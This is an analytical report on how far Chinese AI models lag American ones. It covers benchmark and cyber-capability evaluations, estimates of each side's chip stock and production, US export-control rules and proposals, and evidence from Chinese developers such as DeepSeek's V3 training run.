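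A developer may simply publish its best results, or it may have trained its model towards the well-known tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article about a later Z.ai model, calls a mild form of such training the industry standard and describes companies buying training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. It says American laboratories do this too, so the practice does not by itself make Chinese scores less trustworthy than American ones. But the article also judges GLM-5.3 to be probably narrower than the top American models, and a narrow model loses ground whenever an evaluator adds an unfamiliar test.

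CAISI's private tests avoid this problem, but nobody outside CAISI can check the questions in PortBench or rerun it. CAISI also has a stake in the results, because it belongs to the same department as the bureau that writes the chip controls. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it showed "American AI dominates". A sceptic could suspect CAISI of picking tests that Chinese models fail.

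CAISI's answer is that it committed to its suite of benchmarks in advance and did not select any by their results. A suite chosen in advance could still favour American models, for instance by including many tasks of a kind that American companies train for, but two results count against a strong bias. First, the gap is as large on the hacking puzzles, which CAISI lists as a public benchmark, as on the private tests. Second, Chinese models do not always fall back when the questions are secret. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came second of all models on AA-Briefcase, a set of office tasks that the testing company has never published, with a rating of 1543 against 1574 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

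The cost comparison in the May evaluation is weaker than the capability comparison. CAISI excluded American models that cost much more per token than DeepSeek V4 or did much worse on public benchmarks, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. A different filter could have left a different model. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. The calculation counts only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out the cost of harder tasks. It also uses list prices, which a developer can set below its costs. The result at least did not favor the American model, whereas in September 2025 CAISI had found one American model 35% cheaper on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

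### Why other measurements give other numbers

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In that time, every model that set a new record on its index was American. CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to Epoch AI's, considering how much their methods differ. CAISI runs all the tests itself and fits its model to individual tasks. Epoch AI fits its index to whole benchmarks and gives each one a second parameter for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The index also allows missing results, so it can cover many more models, but two models may have been tested on rather different sets of benchmarks.

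Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese lag may have been near the short end of its range in 2026. This comparison doesn't measure the national lag directly, because it leaves out closed Chinese models and would count an American open-weight model as a follower. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts the gap between the countries at six and a half months, without naming the source in its text. It says computing power alone would predict a gap of about 13 months, and attributes the difference to distillation.

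Other widely quoted figures are percentages. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had shrunk to 3% by October, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The benchmark was LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Converting that gap into months requires knowing when an American model first reached 81.1. The percentage also shrinks as the leaders approach the maximum score of 100. DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 points and Anthropic's missed 16.6, so DeepSeek's missed about 14% more.

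Percentages mean even less on rating scales such as that of LMArena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, because the zero of such a scale is arbitrary. For example, DeepSeek V4's 800 on CAISI's scale is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model, the odds on every task would stay the same, but the gap would fall to 20%. LMArena also measures which answers people like, and users asking everyday questions may not notice a difference that appears on a long programming task. According to the State of AI Report, Chinese models have reached the top five there, but none has taken and held first place.

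These figures help explain why people still talk of China catching up despite the measured lag. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind. In her view, the debate mixes capability with factors that do not show how good China's best model is, such as its supply of engineers and electricity or the popularity of its open-weight models.

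### The lag on cyber tasks

CAISI measured a shorter lag on cyber tasks than overall for GLM-5.2, which was released on 16 June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, CAISI judged it about as capable as Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of a little over four months. CAISI fitted the overall and cyber scales separately. It described 400 points as a tenfold change in odds, a slightly steeper conversion than in May.

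The lag was only four months, but American models had improved so fast in the spring that the difference in capability was large. On ExploitBench, a model receives a vulnerable version of the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, GPT-5.5 reached 41%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 57%.

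In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never succeeded in running code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

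The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best publicly released closed models had completed it in six or seven of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a completed attack is weak evidence that a model could breach a well-guarded target.

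The institutes did not state a lag in months for Kimi K3. They placed it on their combined cyber scale using ExploitBench alone, and they warn that this estimate is less certain than those for other models. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which block many hacking requests from ordinary users. This is appropriate for comparing what the developers have achieved, but the difference between the public versions might be smaller.

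### From Kimi K3 to November 2026

Kimi K3 was the strongest evidence yet that China had caught up. It beat Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 test vision or agentic work and that none tests cyber skills. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, early results put Kimi K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

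The blog's estimates show how much the lag of a single model depends on the index and on the method:

| Measure of Kimi K3 | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, fitted trends | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (blogger's estimate), nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 months |
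| Epoch Capabilities Index (blogger's estimate), fitted trends | 6.1 months |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent work and short programming tasks, which are strengths of Kimi K3. The blogger considers it a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the Epoch index for general ability. But Epoch AI had not yet scored the model, so the blogger estimated a score of 155.5 from the few results available, with an interval of 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch AI's table, American models passed the lower end of that interval in December 2025 and the upper end in April 2026. Based on this estimate, the lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months.

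The projected gap was longer. The blogger estimated that Mythos Preview, released to selected users in April, would score 161. If the national trend continued, Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's release. The trend for Moonshot or Z.ai alone puts the date in late December 2026, a gap of less than nine months. Each projection is extrapolated from a few models.

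Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, tied with Kimi K3 in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives it 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index, against 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 23 October Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists it at 55 on a revised index, in fourth place among comparable models. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

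A month later the same index gave very different results. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published in late November, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 and the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its method again, and Chinese models did worse on the added tests, one of which measures how often a model makes up facts. Kimi K3.1 Pro's eight-point drop therefore doesn't show that the model got worse. The 18-point gap reflects both the new tests and real American progress, and converting it to months would require scores for older American models on the new version of the index.

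Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI report that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and adds that the gap has probably widened since. The article's headline figure of up to nine months is an estimate of how the new limits on rented chips and distillation may affect the gap, not a measurement. The remote-access rule had been in force for little more than a week, so no Chinese model already on the market could reflect it. As of late November 2026, six to seven months is the best-supported figure for the overall lag, but it is more likely to be too low than too high because of American releases since the Epoch report.

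### What benchmark comparisons leave out

A benchmark needs only one working copy of a model. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 and ran it on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips, so the eight-month lag measures the model's capability, not how many customers DeepSeek could serve or how quickly. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 the same way and deliberately avoided Z.ai's own service. This is good practice for comparing models, because a crowded service could lower the scores, but it means the test doesn't capture the shortage that the chip controls are meant to cause.

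Scores are also a poor measure of how much computing a model needed to earn them. On Artificial Analysis's private office tasks, Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Someone who has to complete a million such tasks would care about the time and cost at least as much as about Kimi K3's second-place ranking.

Comparisons of released models don't account for models that developers hold back. CAISI's May evaluation covered only publicly available models, so it left out Mythos Preview, which the July assessment included. scaling01 cites Anthropic's documentation that employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its limited release on 7 April. Counted from February, the projected forward-looking gap grows from 11 months to more than 12. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too. scaling01 thinks American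 companies test for safety much longer before release, and that this could add about a month to the true lag, but public benchmarks don't measure how much each side holds back.

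## Chip counts: how much computing power each side has

A country's *stock* of compute is the total computing power of the working chips its companies can use on a given date. Its *production* is the computing power its chip industry adds in a year. China is much further behind in production than in stock. Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, produces less than 4% as much computing power a year as Nvidia, but Chinese companies can use roughly 14% of the world's AI compute because they have bought, smuggled or rented so many foreign chips.

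China's stock of chips limits the AI models it can train and serve now. Its domestic production matters more for later years, especially if the United States cuts off foreign sources.

### Counting the stock source by source

Aqib Zakaria made the most complete public count of China's computing power in spring 2026, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* He added up every channel he could trace and got a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), the figure used in the earlier calculations about Grok 4.

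| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The low and high ends of the total's range match the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, they are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so a true 90% range would be narrower. But Zakaria claims only to be within an order of magnitude.

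Legal purchases are the most certain part of China's total, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Nvidia's H20 accounts for almost half of this part. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which amount to only 224,000 H100e. Most of the rest are A100s from before October 2022 and the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold in the following year.

Among Chinese designers, Huawei supplied about 701,000 H100e and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head about 70,500. Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and several smaller firms supplied the rest. TSMC manufactured many of Huawei's processors and Korean companies made much of the memory, so these chips are not all Chinese-made.

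For smuggling in 2024, Zakaria used the Center for a New American Security's median estimate of 140,000 chips (CNAS 2025) and counted each chip as one H100. Some were probably weaker A100s, and Epoch AI converts the same estimate to about 103,000 H100e. For 2025, he ran a simulation that picked random values for each uncertain input 200,000 times, and got a median of 312,000 H100e. The median had been 240,000 before news of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to divert some $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, which raised it by 30%.

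Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a larger smuggled stock of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI raised this total to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, and lowered it to account for false or exaggerated allegations, reaching about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market vendors in China by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000.

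Customs records also point to large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

### How much compute China rents

Rented compute is the largest and least certain part of Zakaria's total. He added up known and rumoured projects, mainly a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, then applied a multiplier to account for unreported projects. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper bound assumes that Chinese customers could be using much of the cloud capacity that American laboratories do not rent. According to the post, the lower figure is more likely if press reports are accurate.

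Individual deals are large enough to make such totals plausible. The Online Citizen (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that ByteDance is deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia in a project worth over $2.5 billion. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan. Zakaria counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so the two projects total about 127,500 H100e, an eighth of his estimate for rented compute.

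Chinese companies can probably use rented chips in foreign data centres for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Zakaria doubts that such runs are feasible because data takes too long to travel between China and the foreign data centre, but a run that stays inside one data centre does not send data to China at every step. A reader of Zakaria's article suggested that limits on sending Chinese user data abroad are a bigger obstacle than this delay.

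The November 2026 remote-access rule puts much of this capacity at risk. Without rented chips, Zakaria's total would fall to 1.8 million H100e.

### An estimate from demand

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated that the work Chinese chips do takes 237,000 H100e running around the clock. He counted the computing needed to serve chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems, video generators and surveillance cameras. Business customers need the most, about 50,000. About 300 million casual users together need only about 1,000, because each asks a few short questions a day.

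Chips in service are often idle, for example at night. Corvino assumed they work 55% of the time, which raised his estimate from 237,000 chips to an installed base of about 431,000. For training, he started from the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised them by half for likely underreporting, and scaled them up to cover the companies and state bodies that train models, for a total of 298 million H100-hours a year. He assumed training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours each, which implies about 128,000 chips.

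Serving and training together need about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives a total of about 2.8 million H100e.

Corvino and Zakaria compared results only after both had finished, and they take the agreement as a sign that their estimates are roughly right. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Corvino considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the share of chips in use, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

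The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at night or between training runs, and the 20% assumption accounts for idle training chips again. In Corvino's model, only about 271,000 H100e are in use on average, with training hours averaged over the year. If that is 20% of the total, China has about 1.4 million H100e.

Corvino's low utilisation rate fits an earlier period better than late 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained* described temporary overcapacity in early 2025, after many companies had stopped training their own models. It also described "fake" clusters that had less computing power than advertised. Industry observers expected the surplus to end by the middle of that year. If companies have since put more of their chips to use, the same workload implies that they have fewer chips in total.

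### Think-tank shares and official totals

The Hindustan Times reported in December 2026 that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, attributes nearly a quarter of China's compute supply to remote access and a further fifth to smuggling. Zakaria puts these shares at 36% and 16%. The estimates differ mostly on rented chips. Excluding those, smuggled chips make up about a quarter of the supply in both. The think-tank's shares, combined with Zakaria's figures for legal purchases and Chinese chips, would imply about 600,000 H100e of rented compute, close to the lower bound of 670,000 from the May post.

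The Chinese government reports total computing power in operations per second. A comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second). Converting that total to a chip count requires knowing the number format, because a chip performs more operations per second when each number has fewer bits. An H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers. China's total is about 800,000 H100e if officials counted 8-bit operations, and 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit operations.

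The 16-bit reading is close to Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China, though this may be a coincidence. Official statistics presumably leave out chips rented abroad, may miss smuggled ones, and may include data centres that hardly anyone uses.

### The American side of the ratio

Zakaria compares his total with Epoch AI's estimate that the leading chip designers had sold 20 million H100e worldwide. Epoch AI also found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would be about 14 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google's own TPU chips alone came to almost 4 million H100e, more than Zakaria's central estimate for all of China.

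The ratio between the two sides depends on whether rented chips are counted by owner or by user. Counting by owner gives China 1.8 million H100e and the rest of the world about 18 million, a ratio of ten to one. Counting by user adds the foreign chips that China rents, which raises its total to 2.8 million and lowers the rest of the world's to 17.2 million, or about six to one. Both ratios somewhat overstate the American advantage, because not all of the rest of the world's chips are American. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the ratio between 9 and 12 to one, which fits better with leaving rented chips out of China's total.

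Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. This fits the other figures, since OpenAI's 10% to 15% share of the world's compute at the end of 2025 would be 2 to 3 million H100e.

### Production: Huawei against Nvidia

In a 2026 analysis of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimated that the company would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million. Each Nvidia chip is also several times as fast, so the gap in computing power is much larger. Huawei's chips would be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, the company would produce only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

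This comparison leaves out other designers on both sides. Companies other than Huawei supplied almost a quarter of the Chinese-designed computing power in Zakaria's count. On the American side, Epoch AI reports that shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the whole year.

The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the controls of December 2024 came to about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips for the year divide as follows:

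| Memory source | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Chinese memory makers, especially CXMT, are expanding. But the Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of the HBM3 that CXMT makes is usable. Korean companies began shipping this type of memory in 2022. If Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, it could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, when Nvidia's output could approach 100 million.

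Epoch AI splits this gap into how much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) each company gets and how much computing its chips do per gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, for a total gap of almost 200 to one. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 to one, but Nvidia's chips do nine times as much computing per gigabyte, so the total gap is still about 100 to one. More Chinese memory would therefore help Huawei less and less unless its processors improved faster than planned.

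Huawei's AI chips are unlikely to catch up with Nvidia's soon. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips in China, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects its circuits to stay about half as dense as TSMC's until 2030. Huawei wants to stack layers of circuits, but its first AI chip with this design is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

Epoch AI also tested assumptions more favourable to Huawei. If the company smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. If Chinese memory makers expanded very fast until 2030, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. Even 18 million is less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. Epoch AI calls the 2030 calculation much rougher than the others because it assumes a chip whose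 specifications Huawei has not published.

### Forecasts of faster Chinese growth

The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's projections, because market share doesn't measure volume. Suppose China buys 1 million H100e in one year, 40% of them Chinese, and 500,000 in a later year, 90% of them Chinese. Domestic supply would grow only from 400,000 to 450,000, while total purchases would halve. Export controls can raise the Chinese share just by keeping foreign chips out.

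Still, outsiders have underestimated Huawei before. The US government said in 2025 that the company could make 200,000 AI chips that year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire used 400,000 as his middle estimate and 800,000 as a very aggressive one. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000, four times the government's figure. But even with his aggressive assumptions, McGuire found that Huawei's computing output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving so quickly.

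The Institute for Progress estimates Huawei's output at less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Its estimates, which David Feith cited in testimony in June 2026, put Huawei's output for the year at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents and American output at 6.89 million. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so Huawei's range is roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100e.

Production on this scale would soon widen the gap between the two stocks. If China had added only Huawei's 880,000 H100e in 2026, and the rest of the world only Nvidia's 23 million, China's total would have risen from 2.8 million to 3.7 million and everyone else's from 17 million to 40 million. The ratio would have grown from about 6:1 to 11:1. But Chinese companies also rented and smuggled some of Nvidia's new chips, which slows the change. Closing those channels would therefore matter more than the size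 of today's stock suggests.

### What an H100-equivalent hides

A count of 8-bit operations can understate how useful a chip is. The H20 does only about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, but its fast memory suits it to running trained models for users. A model processes many words of a user's question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. But it generates the answer one piece of text at a time and has to read its stored parameters again for each piece, so memory speed limits how fast it can produce the answer.

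ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for serving models. If each H20 counted as a whole H100, China's legally bought chips would come to 1.7 million H100e instead of 460,000, and its total would come to 4.1 million. This count would overstate China's capacity for training, but it may better reflect how many users China can serve.

Huawei's output also looks better when measured by memory speed. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 will be 3.2% of Nvidia's by this measure, against about 1% by arithmetic speed. Nvidia would still lead by more than 30 to one, but the choice of measure matters for rules that set a precise ratio.

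Other omissions hide American advantages. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that China could make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The article points out that Nvidia's newer chips run about twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Older chips lack this ability, and a count of 8-bit operations ignores it.

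It then compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest type in a few large data centres. The other has about 7 million mostly weak chips. The second country has to split each task across more chips, which then spend more time exchanging results, and the article argues that it could not train the next generation of leading models at all. The second country's chips are a deliberately extreme case, but real Chinese clusters are small too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 100,000 H100e, or 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

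Software also affects how much of a chip's computing power is usable. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 76% of an H100's 16-bit speed on paper, but reached only 60% in tests by DeepSeek. At 60%, the 650,000 chips of this type in Zakaria's count would be worth 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000. Huawei's programming tools are younger than Nvidia's, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation.

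Better software can also multiply how much the same machine produces. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia system produced 1,920 pieces of text per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Chinese engineers could close part of the compute gap this way, although American companies can use many of the same improvements.

### Rules that limit totals

Most American controls have limited the performance of each chip. Buyers can get around this by acquiring many chips just below the limit, so some rules and proposals limit quantity instead. The first large attempt was the January 2025 framework on AI diffusion, which the government never enforced. It would have capped most countries' imports from 2025 to 2027 at a combined performance of about 50,000 H100s per country, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025).

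The current rule and the main proposals for China differ in what they measure:

| Rule or proposal | Limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 rule of January 2026 | Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed 50% of its US shipments | In force, but China has in effect blocked H200 imports |
| Letter from Representative John Moolenaar | Chinese compute may not exceed 10% of US compute | A proposal; Moolenaar has since moved to a different approach |
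| Moolenaar's SCALE Act | Exported chips may have up to 110% of the performance of the best chips China makes at scale | A bill introduced in spring 2026 |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan | The US keeps 8 or 9 times as much compute as China, and sells only chips that match China's own | A proposal in an essay |

The 50% limit is the easiest to apply, because officials need only Nvidia's sales figures, but it is loose. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that it could allow as many as 2 million H200s into China. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so that many would add 2 million H100e, more than twice Huawei's output for 2026, and raise Zakaria's total from 2.8 to 4.8 million.

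H200s would be useful even though Nvidia has newer chips. The Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 still mainly used chips of the H200's generation. For now, the Chinese government limits sales more than the American rule does because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. The Hindustan Times reports that many H200s are said to be in Hong Kong, and that Beijing could let them in to ease the shortage.

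Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on China, made his 10% proposal in a letter to the Commerce Secretary in December 2025. Under it, the US would approve sales only while it had at least ten times China's compute. The available estimates do not show whether the US meets that threshold. Sales could go ahead at a ratio of 12 to one, the top of Phillips-Robins and Tan's range, but would have to stop at 9 to one. Counting rented chips as Chinese lowers the ratio to six to one, and using the high end of Zakaria's range lowers it to about three to one.

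The SCALE Act ties exports to the performance of Chinese chips rather than to national totals. The H200 would probably fail its test now, since it has about 32% more processing power than the Ascend 910C. But regulators would have to decide which Chinese chips count, because much of the 910C's supply used processors from TSMC and memory from Korea. If the law counted only chips that China can make by itself, the comparison might be with the newer Ascend 950, which has about half of an H100's 8-bit speed. Regulators would also have to decide what "at scale" means, when estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips. A performance limit alone would still let Chinese companies buy any number of permitted chips.

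Phillips-Robins and Tan, both at the Carnegie Endowment, accept that the administration wants to sell chips to China and ask how many it can sell without giving up the American advantage. Their target ratio of US to Chinese compute, 8 or 9 to 1, is slightly below their estimate of the current ratio, which leaves room for some sales. The target would also let China's compute grow in proportion to America's, so if the US doubled its compute, China could double its own.

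They recognise that officials would have to estimate smuggling, Chinese production and how long old chips last. They object to a yearly official count because a mistake would affect a whole year of sales, and the chips sold would stay in use for years after anyone corrected it. They suggest a stricter ratio if underestimating China is the greater danger, and a looser one if needlessly harming American companies is.

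The errors in the chip counts are large compared with the sales that a target ratio would allow. If the US side has 18 million H100e and China has 1.8 million, a 9-to-1 target would allow sales of 200,000 more H200s, and an 8-to-1 target would allow 450,000. Zakaria's and Epoch AI's central estimates of smuggling alone differ by 208,000.

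## Company evidence: what Chinese developers did with scarce chips

Chinese developers' papers, earnings calls and service notices show some of the work that companies gave up when chips ran short, which chip totals do not show. Until late 2026, the companies mostly kept their best chips for training and let customers wait. The remote-access rule of November 2026 may change this, because some developers rent chips abroad mainly to train their models.

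According to South China Morning Post's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*, Tencent president Martin Lau told analysts in November 2023 that the company would try to move much of its inference to weaker chips and keep most of its high-performance chips for training. The US had extended its controls to Nvidia's H800 a month earlier. Lau also expected business customers to find it harder to rent AI chips from Tencent's cloud service.

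### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, the company wrote in its technical report that training took just under 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. It estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. It warned that this covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data.

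DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. If V3 took that many operations in the hours DeepSeek reported, the chips ran at about 29% of their 16-bit peak, within the range that Denain and Wu assume for the H800. The run still took unusually few chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on H100s, eleven times as many, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates its performance as comparable to V3's or worse.

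Soon after the release, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. That fairly describes the final training run, but when DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 became famous in January 2025, many people took the figure for the full cost of developing a leading model. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says that the apparent fall in costs, together with R1's low prices, caused technology shares to plunge and led some people to argue that the export controls had backfired. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert called the cited numbers "not yet true", then added a correction that the mistake was mostly the public's, since DeepSeek had disclosed what it left out.

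Final training runs took about 12% of Z.ai's research and development compute spending and 23% of MiniMax's. If V3's final run took a similar share of DeepSeek's, DeepSeek's total would be roughly $25 million to $45 million at the same rental price, excluding salaries.

V3 shows that a national shortage of chips did not prevent a training run of this size in 2024. The run used less than 0.1% of the Chinese stock that Zakaria later estimated, and DeepSeek also had 10,000 A100s from before the controls. The run is poor evidence about the effect of well-designed controls, because the H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023 and matched the H100 in arithmetic speed. RAND argues that DeepSeek would have struggled more with the H20, which is 6.7 times slower at arithmetic. On that measure alone, the same run would have needed about 13,700 H20s. That would have been harder to engineer,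 but China later bought about 1.5 million H20s.

Even so, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. This is consistent with V3's success if the shortage mainly affected experiments and serving models to users.

There are hints that the chip shortage later constrained DeepSeek's flagship model as well. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 49 billion parameters active at a time, trained on 33 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, its pretraining took about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as V3's. That increase took sixteen months, in which the worldwide trend of fivefold growth a year would have produced a more than eightfold increase. But American developers were also moving compute from pretraining to post-training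 in those months, so the gap is weak evidence of a chip constraint. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best models by three to six months in reasoning.

### Slow services and suspended subscriptions

In July 2025, days after releasing Kimi K2, Moonshot wrote on X that "Kimi K2 is SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW". The Indian newspaper Mint reported at the time that usage limits and dropped connections were becoming common on Chinese AI services, while the best-funded laboratories still launched training runs comparable in scale to Western ones. It also cited a report by The Information that DeepSeek had delayed its next model to avoid similar problems.

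The timing of the Kimi K2 overload is consistent with an effect of the controls, because the US had halted sales of the H20, the chip Chinese developers preferred for inference, three months earlier. But a new model that suddenly becomes popular can overload a service in any country, so the case is only suggestive.

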